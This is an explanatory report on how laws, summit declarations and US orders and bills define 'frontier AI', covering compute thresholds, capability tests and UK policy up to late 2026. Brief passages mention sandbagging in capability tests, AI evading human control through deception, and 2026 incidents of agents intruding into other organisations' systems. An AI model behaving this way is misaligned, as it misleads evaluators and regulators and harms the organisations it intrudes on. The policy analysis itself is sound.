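# How laws and declarations define frontier AI

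## What a legal definition of frontier AI has to do

Frontier AI is a policy term for the most capable AI models at a given time. Since 2023, governments have used it, or a similar term, to single out a small group of models and their developers for duties that other developers do not have. The term has no settled technical meaning. Each law or declaration has its own definition, so a model can count as frontier AI in one jurisdiction but not in another.

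Rules on frontier AI differ less in the duties they contain than in their scope. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, compares nine sets of rules and commitments, six of them US state bills. All nine include duties to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce a model's risks. They differ in who bears these duties, how large a model must be, and which harms count. A law's definitions may therefore matter more to a developer than its list of duties.

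The usual reason for not putting the same duties on everyone who trains a model is that a safety framework requires staff and money, and most models do not warrant one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing an earlier AI safety bill, describes thresholds as the standard legal device for limiting who has these duties. A law sets a fixed value for some quantity and applies heavier duties to whoever exceeds it. Thresholds are common in other fields. US labour law exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping duties, and the Federal Reserve more closely supervises banks with $250 billion or more in assets.

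A law could also use the phrase "frontier model" without defining it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (2024), from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, argues that some companies would then comply out of caution with rules that did not apply to them. Others would wrongly think themselves exempt and incur penalties. Weaker compliance and more litigation over what the phrase means would also harm the public.

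### Models and training compute

US statutes usually start from the term "foundation model", meaning a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The EU AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for one that competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many products. The two terms cover much the same models. A small model that runs on a laptop can meet both definitions, so a law aimed at the most advanced models needs a further test.

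Lawmakers have most often defined frontier AI by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. The similar abbreviation FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second. In an example from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), an Nvidia A100 chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, 10^25 operations would keep about 53,000 such chips busy for a week. In practice the job would need more chips, because they run below their rated speed.

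Nobody has to count the operations one by one. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the computer first runs the model forward to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then works backward through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and this takes about twice as much. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) adds the two passes together and arrives at roughly six operations per parameter per token. Hence the rule of thumb:

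training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the figure Meta reported. Although the facts about the model are not in dispute, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 classify it differently, because its training compute is nearly four times the EU threshold of 10^25 operations and well under half of California's threshold of 10^26.

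Because the formula multiplies two quantities, a large amount of data does not by itself produce a large total. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the same rule to Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Meta used, yet the estimate comes to only 1.7 × 10^24. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on any one token, the convention is to count only the active parameters. The rule covers only the main training run, known as pre-training, and the later stages that turn the raw model into a usable assistant add to the total.

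### Three kinds of test

A law can define frontier AI with a *compute threshold*, based on the compute used to train a model; a *capability test*, based on what the model can do; or a *developer-size test*, based on its developer's revenue or spending. These tests can first be applied at different times, and they depend on information that different people hold.

A developer can apply a compute threshold before training starts, because it has to book chips and budget for the run and so already knows roughly how many parameters and tokens it plans to use. Only the developer has the exact figures, but outsiders have some ways to check them. Heim and Koessler point out that companies that rent out computing power can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that very large training runs need so many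 chips and so much energy that regulators can tell which companies are attempting them.

Deciding which computation to count is difficult. Training runs fail and restart from a saved copy, and developers abandon some branches of the work and use existing models to generate training data for new ones. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that a rule excluding repeated computation and discarded branches would let developers leave substantial parts of their work out of the total. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that no standard counting method existed, but they thought the details were not critical because training compute was growing about fourfold a year. That seems right for a model ten times over the threshold, but it is less reassuring for one just below it, where a developer has the most to gain from a favourable counting method.

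A capability test comes closer to what lawmakers are worried about. It may measure whether a model can do a specific dangerous thing, or whether it performs as well as the best existing models. Either test requires a model to examine, so the result comes late in training or after it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that it is hard to impose a duty that a developer must carry out before anyone can tell whether the duty applies. A capability test can support rules about releasing a model, but it is a poor basis for rules about securing one that is still in training.

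Checking is also harder. The developer holds the model and usually runs the first tests, and an outside examiner needs access, expertise and time. Heim and Koessler list ways the results can still mislead. Small changes in the wording of a question can shift them a lot, and failing to draw out an ability does not prove that the model lacks it. Developers may choose tests that suit them, or the model may score below its real level, which researchers call sandbagging.

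Better testing could reduce those problems, but it would do less to address an objection in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. If discovering a dangerous ability brings a developer under regulation, the developer has a reason not to look for one. Governments and the public currently learn much of what they know about these models from the developers' own investigations, so such a law could cut off the evidence it depends on.

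Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a developer-size test. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to do so in the current one. A company can tell from its accounts and budget whether it is covered before it trains anything, and auditors and regulators already know how to examine financial records. They also expect the figure to need less revision than a technical threshold, because the set of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the models do. A firm might try to stay below the line by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law have long had ways of treating commonly controlled companies as one, and with so few firms involved, such splitting would be easy to spot.

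A test of company size doesn't measure anything about a particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan see this as an advantage because they want the law to cover a company's conduct as a whole, including how it protects its research secrets from theft. But they concede that the main drawback is that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, smaller companies will be building those models, and the test will leave those companies out.

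Drafters can combine the tests. A definition that joins a compute threshold and a size test with "or" covers everyone who meets either one, while "and" limits it to those who meet both.

### Proxies, over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A proxy is something measurable that stands in for something harder to measure. A bank's assets, for example, are a proxy for the damage its failure would do. Training compute is a less direct proxy for the risk a model poses. Heim and Koessler describe three relationships that connect them. More compute tends to lower a model's "loss", or prediction error, lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability tends to go with greater risk. All three relationships are imprecise, and the last depends heavily on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. They conclude that compute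 is a very crude proxy for risk and should be used only as a first filter to decide who gets a closer look.

LawAI adds that definitions built from several layers of proxies are especially prone to drift from their purpose. One reason is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people aim at it.

LawAI sees the appeal of defining the category by risk, because the law could then leave out a highly capable model that is demonstrably safe. But risk is even harder to measure than capability, and such a new technology has little record of past harm to estimate from. LawAI also discusses an "epistemic element", which would separate well-understood models from unfamiliar ones. US chemicals law similarly treats a substance as new if it is missing from a list that the Environmental Protection Agency keeps, and manufacturers need permission to make new substances. Under such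 a rule, models would leave the frontier category as regulators came to understand them, but somebody would still have to decide when that had happened or find another proxy for it.

Any proxy will misclassify some cases. A definition is *over-inclusive* when it covers models or companies that do not present the problem the law is meant to address, and *under-inclusive* when it leaves out some that do. Over-inclusion imposes needless costs on companies and takes up the regulator's attention. Raising or lowering a threshold mostly trades one error for the other. In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler placed the leading models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, a range that includes Llama 3.1 405B. A threshold at 10^25 covered models already in use, while one at 10^26 was meant for the next generation, at some risk of missing a dangerous model that already existed.

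Over time, a fixed compute threshold can become both more under-inclusive and more over-inclusive. As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability, so more capable models fall below the threshold. Computing also gets cheaper, which lets smaller companies and eventually universities cross it. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years, and they put the computing cost of a 10^26-operation training run at around $70 million, assuming rental prices they call optimistic. The same threshold may end up covering an unremarkable model from a modest firm while missing a more capable one that was trained more efficiently.

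### A number in the statute or a number set by an agency

If the right number keeps changing, the law has to specify who may change it. LawAI distinguishes statutory definitions, which a legislature enacts, from regulatory definitions, which an agency issues under powers a statute gives it. An agency can usually act faster than a legislature and has more technical staff. A statute has greater democratic legitimacy and is immune to several kinds of lawsuit that can defeat a regulation. Many US regimes use both, with a general definition in the statute and a detailed one from the agency.

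LawAI gives US export controls on supercomputers as a cautionary example. In the 1990s, the controls defined supercomputers by how many millions of theoretical operations they could perform per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon reached that threshold, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers. Later the unit of measurement became obsolete, so adjusting the threshold was of little use. LawAI judges that the controls were ineffective at best for several years.

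Even agencies are slow to change their rules. To amend a federal regulation, an agency must normally publish a proposal, take public comments, respond to them, publish the final rule and then wait 30 to 60 days before it takes effect. The steps up to publication take several months to several years, and White House review of economically important rules typically adds months. An agency can skip parts of this procedure for "good cause", as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the waiting period for a rule on exports of AI chips to China. Congress can also shorten the procedure by statute or set the agency a deadline.

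Recent Supreme Court decisions have made an agency's definition easier to challenge in court. Until 2024, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute under *Chevron* deference. LawAI illustrates this with a dispute over the term "small electric motor". The Department of Energy read it to include motors of up to 3 horsepower, manufacturers objected to anything above 1, and in 2011 a court upheld the department's reading because it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. A court hearing the same case now would decide for itself which reading was better, unless Congress had clearly told the department to define the term.

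A statute can expressly let an agency define "frontier AI" and update the definition, but LawAI shows that such a grant is hard to word. A power to revise the number of operations in a compute threshold may not include a power to switch to another measure when compute stops being informative. A very broad grant gives unelected officials control over which models the law covers, and it could be challenged under the "major questions" doctrine, by which courts require clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political significance. LawAI imagines an agency that has used a compute threshold for ten years when a new kind of system appears that is highly capable and cheap to train. If the agency then adds a capability test to cover it, a sceptical court might find that Congress never clearly allowed this. These are doctrines of federal law, and a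 state agency works under its own state's rules.

Heim and Koessler mention a threshold that moves by formula, for instance one tenth of the compute used to train the largest model so far, which would reduce the reliance on either body. Somebody would have to establish which model that was and how much compute it took, and developers do not always publish the figure. Heim and Koessler would still let regulators override the formula, because it does not account for whether models of that size have turned out to be dangerous.

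## The Bletchley Declaration and British usage, 2023 to 2026

"Frontier AI" became a government term in the second half of 2023. When four AI companies set up an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum that July, the analyst firm Futurum Group remarked in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group* that "frontier models" was not yet a widely accepted name. In November, 28 countries and the European Union used the word "frontier" in a joint declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, an English country house.

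### The definitions of 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Anderljung and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies, had defined the term earlier that summer. It defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A model could lead every test of mathematics and translation and still fall outside this definition if nobody had reason to think it could help cause serious harm. The word "could" lets a regulator act on a reasonable suspicion before anyone has demonstrated the dangerous ability, but someone has to judge which models to suspect.

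The Forum's founders left danger out of their definition. Their launch statement, *Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI launch Frontier Model Forum*, describes frontier models as large-scale machine-learning models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this covers only the next generation of models, because no existing model exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones.

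The British government needed to define frontier AI to set the agenda for its 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Its *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, released shortly before the summit, acknowledges that AI is hard to define while it changes so quickly. "For the purposes of the Summit", the paper defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can do many different kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Because of the word "match", the definition included the leading models that companies were already selling and any rival that caught up with them.

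The government chose this group of models because of the dangers they might pose. According to the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the summit would select AI systems by their potential risks, and officials expected to find the most dangerous capabilities at the frontier of general-purpose AI and in some narrower systems. Because the definition uses capability as a proxy for danger, a harmless model still counts as frontier AI if it is capable enough. Training compute is used elsewhere as a similar proxy for capability.

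### The Declaration's sentence, phrase by phrase

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the countries agreed that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier of AI and described that frontier in one long sentence.

The Bletchley Declaration's definition of frontier AI begins with "highly capable general-purpose AI models, including foundation models". The term "general-purpose" excludes a program that only plays chess or only scores loan applications, however well it does so. The mention of foundation models adds little, but it may have reassured readers who were used to the American term.

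These models are ones that "could perform a wide variety of tasks", where the British definition had "can". The difference is small, but "could" includes abilities that a model may have but no one has yet drawn out, such as those that appear only after further training or with extra software tools. The Declaration contains no explanation of the change, so it may not have been deliberate.

The countries also included "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". Narrow AI is built for one kind of task. A briefing from Ditchley (2024) gives the example of AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts protein structures and may speed up drug discovery. The briefing notes that narrow systems tend to be smaller and cheaper to train than general ones. A compute threshold would easily miss a small system that helped someone design a toxin, but the Declaration's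 wording could include it. The Declaration does not define "relevant", though the countries named cybersecurity and biotechnology as the fields that worried them most.

The sentence ends with the phrase about matching or exceeding today's most advanced models, and it is unclear whether this phrase also applies to narrow AI. If the words between the dashes are an aside, the comparison applies only to general-purpose models, and a narrow system qualifies simply because it could cause harm. If the comparison applies to both, a narrow system must also match the leading models, which is an odd requirement for a system that does only one job. The comparison makes sense for narrow AI only within a particular field. AlphaFold, for example, is far better than a chatbot at predicting protein structures but cannot do most of what a chatbot does.

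Even for general-purpose models, "match or exceed" is imprecise. A model might equal the leading models at programming but be well behind them in biology, and the Declaration does not specify whether it must match all of their capabilities or only some. It also gives no margin of error. Two models with slightly different scores on the same test may be equally useful in practice, and different tests may rank them differently. A regulator would have to choose the tests, decide how close counts as a match, and find someone to run the comparison.

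### Which day is "today"?

"Today's most advanced models" could refer to the most advanced models in November 2023, when the countries agreed the text, or to the most advanced models whenever somebody applies it.

If the date is fixed, the category can only grow, because any later model that equals the best of November 2023 belongs to it permanently. Meta's researchers described Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, as comparable in quality to GPT-4, one of the most advanced models at the time of the summit. It would count, and so would every cheaper model that later reached the same level. After a few years the category would cover many ordinary products, as a fixed compute threshold does once computing becomes cheap. One advantage of the fixed reading is that a model whose abilities were worrying in 2023 stays in the category when another company releases a stronger one, since that release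 does not make the older model's abilities harmless.

If the comparison date moves, the category stays small. Llama 3.1 405B drops out once the leading models are clearly ahead of it, even though anyone who downloaded it can keep using it. A model's status would also depend on its competitors, so a developer could not tell from its own records whether its model qualifies. The Declaration does not limit the comparison to released models, so a company with a powerful unreleased model could raise the standard for everyone else without outsiders knowing.

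British documents mostly support reading "frontier AI" as a category whose contents change over time. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) states that "as of October 2023" the definition mainly covered foundation models that consist of very large neural networks. The inclusion of a date suggests that officials expected the category's contents to change. In a statement to UK Parliament after the summit, the government described the Declaration as an "initial, mutual understanding of frontier AI". New Zealand joined in October 2024, and its government probably did not mean to express concern only about models that were by then a year old.

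Later usage refers even more clearly to the newest models. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Kanishka Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told Parliament on 7 September 2026 that frontier models could increasingly complete long tasks with little human help. He cited government tests which found that the length of the cyber tasks such models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, a standard fixed in November 2023 would soon be of little use for identifying the most advanced models.

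### A definition without a number

The countries at Bletchley could leave these questions open because the Declaration imposes no duties that a court could enforce. In it, the countries "resolve" to cooperate, "affirm" that developers of frontier AI have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and "encourage" companies to be open about their plans to measure and reduce risks. A company that wrongly thinks itself exempt faces no penalty, so LawAI's main worry about undefined terms in a statute does not apply.

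The countries also left the details to national governments. The Declaration provides for "classifications and categorisations of risk based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", where appropriate. A shared numerical threshold would have required the United States, China, the EU and the other participants to agree on which companies it should cover, so the looser wording probably made agreement easier. But two governments can support the Declaration and still disagree about whether a particular model is frontier AI. The EU adopted a similar "match or exceed" test in its AI Act, where legal duties depend on the answer, and added a compute threshold.

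### The Seoul wording of 2024

South Korea and the UK hosted the next summit, in Seoul, in May 2024. *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), a note by the law firm Freshfields, reports that frontier AI at the summit meant highly capable general-purpose "models or systems" that can do many kinds of task and "match or exceed" what the most advanced models can do.

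A system is a model together with the software around it, such as a web browser, a memory or a program that lets it act as an agent. The same model may be able to do much more in one system than in another, so adding systems widens the definition. The Seoul wording also drops "today's", which makes it more natural to read the definition as moving with the technology, although "the most advanced AI models" still has to mean the most advanced at some particular time. It no longer mentions narrow AI, so a specialised biology tool that might have counted under the Bletchley wording falls outside it.

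The main result for companies was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) summarises them as three outcomes on frontier AI safety that developers accepted. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that 16 firms had agreed at the start. The British government later added others to its list. Because the commitments are voluntary, each company can decide which of its products are frontier AI.

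According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations also agreed at Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds, including a common view of when a model's capabilities would pose "severe risks" unless the developer took precautions. These thresholds mark the point at which a frontier model becomes too dangerous to develop or release without safeguards, not which models count as frontier AI. They therefore depend on evidence about specific abilities, such as helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon.

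### How British governments have used the term

In Britain, the term first entered the name of a government team in September 2023, when the Foundation Model Taskforce, set up that spring, became the Frontier AI Taskforce. At the Bletchley summit the team became the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models. It took its present name, the AI Security Institute, in February 2025. In a statement that month, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) described the institute's closer ties with the national security agencies and announced a new team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

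The institute tests models by arrangement with the companies that build them, so it can work without a legal definition of frontier AI. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) simply refers to "the most advanced AI systems" and to two years spent testing leading models.

Under these arrangements, the institute depends on the decisions of developers and the US government. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley to let it examine models before release, but Computer Weekly cited a Politico report from April 2024 that three of them had not yet done so. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that in 2026 the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the US from examining frontier models. By 12 October 2026 the institute had resumed testing models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A law giving the institute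 a right of access would have to specify which models it covered, and it might still be hard to enforce against a company in California.

Ministers first made a formal case for such duties in February 2024, under the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak. In the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation government response*, they argued for future targeted, binding requirements on developers of highly capable general-purpose models. They treated highly capable narrow AI as a separate category, for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones within a field such as biology. Comparing narrow models with others in the same field resolved the ambiguity about narrow systems in the Bletchley sentence.

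Labour won the election that July and used the King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned legislation, to promise requirements for developers of "the most powerful" AI models. That phrase had no definition either. No bill followed under Keir Starmer, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* found no sign of one under his successor, Andy Burnham.

Such a bill would not cover most AI. Narayan's parliamentary answer of April 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*, stated that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use" (Narayan, 2026). Under this policy, the financial regulator deals with AI in banking and the communications regulator with AI in broadcasting, whichever model is used. A frontier AI law would be an exception to this policy, and the size of the exception would depend on how the law defined frontier AI.

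### The position in late 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents carrying out tasks for OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute did things nobody had intended. Narayan described these incidents in his statement of 7 September, but the actions he listed did not include a bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI bill, citing the scale and seriousness of the threats that AI systems pose to human rights (quoted in Mondaq). In a letter of 23 September to another committee, Narayan (2026) promised only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

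He went a little further in his speech of 12 October, saying "We will legislate wherever necessary," according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, replied that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

A week after the speech, the government proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* dates the amendment to 19 October and reports that secondary legislation, the detailed rules ministers make under an act, will follow after consultation with industry.

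Commentators disagree about how much the clause would do, and when an MP asked the minister for an example of what it would cover, he said he might have to write to her. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical opinion piece, describes broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models, and penalise those that refuse. Smith says a developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Miller, who works at a company that monitors its own AI agents, thinks the clause is too weak. In *Cyber security*, he describes a power to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and points out that a company that never supervised its agent could not lose oversight of it.

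On both accounts, the clause works without a definition of frontier AI, because whether it applies depends on an incident or an essential service's reliance on a model, not on how advanced the model is. It could cover an old and fairly weak model that a power company used carelessly, but might not cover the world's most capable model if no essential service used it and nothing had gone wrong. Such a rule won't go out of date as models improve. But it gives the government little power over a developer before an incident, whereas Bletchley-style safety testing is meant to take place before release.

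Other proposals would need a definition. Infosecurity Magazine noted that the success of a mandatory incident-reporting scheme would depend partly on what counts as "frontier". On 18 November 2026, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance. It identified ten gaps, including the lack of legal powers to obtain access to models and to halt their deployment. The first gap it listed was the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The countries at Seoul had agreed two and a half years earlier to develop such thresholds together.

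Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, had offered a different kind of definition in September. His private member's bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, would ban artificial superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines this as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can displace, evade or disable the human authorities responsible. This is close to the approach of Anderljung and colleagues, since it depends on a dangerous ability and not on a comparison with other models. It also shares the usual weakness of capability tests, which is that proving a system has the ability could require building the system first. The bill had no government backing, and Mondaq thought it unlikely to get far.

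On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he wanted developers to report incidents quickly and let independent experts check how they manage risks. He also promised to pass the cyber bill and to chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The published plans did not include a frontier AI bill. In early December 2026, frontier AI therefore remained a working description in Britain, with no legal definition or special duties attached.

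### Objections to the word "frontier"

Some critics, including the philosopher Gina Helfrich, object to the term "frontier AI" itself. In a 2024 paper, Helfrich argued that people worried about AI exterminating humanity had promoted the term, and that the British taskforce and summit had then spread it. She argues that it renames large generative models that already do psychological, social and environmental harm, and moves attention from those harms to hypothetical disasters. She also objects to the colonial associations of "frontier", because a few Western companies build the models while people in poorer countries are likely to suffer much of the damage.

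The industry helped spread the word "frontier", which gives critics another reason for suspicion, because companies that help define a regulated category can define it in their own favour. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be*, described the Frontier Model Forum as possibly the first true AI lobby, which aimed to help craft new rules.

Defenders of the term can point out that, before mentioning the frontier, the Bletchley Declaration listed fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content, along with AI's use in housing, employment and justice, and called these issues "critically important". British officials also acknowledged in their discussion paper that some experts thought some of the risks were overstated, and they called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". On this view, frontier AI is one subject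 among several, and ordinary regulators can deal with the others where AI is used.

The incidents of 2026 have weakened the claim that frontier risks are only speculative. Agents that break into other organisations' computers are a present harm, although much smaller than the disasters Helfrich calls hypothetical. Her point about attention is harder to answer, because the Declaration listed everyday harms and gave general support to existing international efforts, while frontier risks received their own agenda, further summits and, in Britain, a specialised institute.

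In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) reported in October that the government was still struggling to agree on which risks its rules should address. The two parliamentary committees started from different problems, one from threats to human rights and the other from the most capable models. A bill based on human rights could cover a simple program that unfairly rejects job applicants, but a bill that used the Bletchley definition would not, however many people the program affected.

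## The first compute thresholds in the United States, 2023 and 2024

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which contained the first US compute threshold for AI models. The order defines advanced models in two ways, by what a dangerous model can do and by the number of computing operations used in training. California legislators used the same number a few months later in a bill called SB 1047. Much of the argument over that bill was about whether training compute or training cost was a sensible basis for regulating AI at all.

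### The dual-use foundation model

The order's term for an advanced model is "dual-use foundation model". "Dual-use" comes from export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military uses. According to the text in the Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a model must meet all of these conditions:

- its training data is broad;
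- it generally uses self-supervision, which means that it learns by predicting parts of its training data and not from labels that people have added;
- it contains at least tens of billions of parameters;
- it is applicable across a wide range of contexts;
- it performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

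The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to produce or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software weaknesses automatically across many targets; and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if it has safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests.

Like the definition by Anderljung and colleagues, this one makes danger part of what an advanced model is. It describes the government's worry reasonably well, but a company would have had trouble applying it. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing these models or showed an intent to. The reports had to cover planned or ongoing training, the security of that training, who held the finished model's weights (its parameters), and the results of red-team tests,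 in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. A company therefore had to report a training run before it could know whether the model would be good at anything dangerous. Even with a finished model to test, it would have had to decide for itself what counted as a "serious" risk or an "easy" modification, and a company that preferred not to report could have decided doubtful cases in its own favour.

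### The interim trigger of 10^26 operations

The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the "technical conditions" for reporting and update them regularly. Until the Secretary defined them, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

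LawAI calls this a placeholder definition and contrasts its simple, objective criteria with the subjective judgments in the descriptive definition. For a general-purpose model, the reporting duty depended only on whether its compute exceeded 10^26 operations, regardless of how dangerous the model was. The threshold counted both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer could not avoid the duty by switching number formats.

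The two definitions cover quite different models. A model with 20 billion parameters satisfies "tens of billions". If it were trained on 36 trillion tokens, as Qwen3-8B was, it would need about 4.3 × 10^24 operations by the rule of thumb, or roughly 4 per cent of the interim threshold of 10^26. Such a model could meet every condition of the descriptive definition without anyone having to report it. In June 2024 a committee of the California legislature estimated that the most advanced models had used about 10^25 operations, so the general threshold probably applied to no existing model when Biden signed the order.

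In biology, the mismatch runs the other way, and the interim trigger covered models that the definition left out. A model with 5 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens of sequence data passes 10^23 operations, the trigger for biological models, but it has too few parameters to be a dual-use foundation model, and its data is arguably not "broad" either. The trigger was probably set lower for biology because specialised biological models are much smaller than chatbots, so a threshold of 10^26 would never have applied to them. The lower threshold covered models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, but the order gives no percentage. A developer who mixed in enough ordinary text might have claimed the higher threshold, which is a thousand times as large.

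The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. Under the interim definition, a cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, were joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a combined theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed would take about 320,000 of the A100 chips described earlier, and a cluster running at it would perform 10^26 operations in less than twelve days. A planned rule would have required US cloud companies to report foreign customers training models with potential for cyberattacks. Until the Secretary set other conditions, the rule was to apply to models that both needed more than 10^26 operations and were trained on a cluster of this size.

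President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* lists it as defunct. Its compute threshold outlasted it because, as CSIS notes, state legislators modeled the high compute thresholds in their own bills on the order.

Trump's own order, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, relies on a capability test. Under the text in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, classified tests of a model's cyber abilities determine whether it qualifies. The scheme is voluntary, so being unable to see the tests is less risky for a company than it would be under a law with penalties.

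### "Covered model" in SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. The bill required much more than reporting. Before training a covered model, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol, protect the model against theft, and be able to shut it down. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which mainly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from weapons, cyberattacks or a model acting with little supervision. From 2026, the developer also had to hire an outside auditor every year.

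The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) defines a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, at a cost of more than $100 million. The developer calculates this cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training, excluding salaries and data. A company that owns its chips would use the rental price instead of its own costs, which are probably lower.

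Because a model must pass both tests, the practical threshold is the larger of 10^26 operations and the number of operations that $100 million buys. In July 2024 the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) thought the two were about the same. LawAI put the cost of 10^26 operations above $100 million, in which case the cost test initially excluded no models that passed the compute test. At Heim and Koessler's more optimistic figure of $70 million, $100 million already bought 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If compute prices halved every 2.1 years, as in the estimate they cite, the practical threshold would reach about 2.8 × 10^26 two years later and keep rising. The bill also raised the dollar figure with inflation each year from 2026.

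### The draft that covered similar performance

The version that the California Senate passed in May 2024 had no cost test. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained with that much in 2024. The comparison would use common benchmarks of general ability. LawAI explains that the second test was meant to keep the law from going out of date as developers learned to get more ability from less compute.

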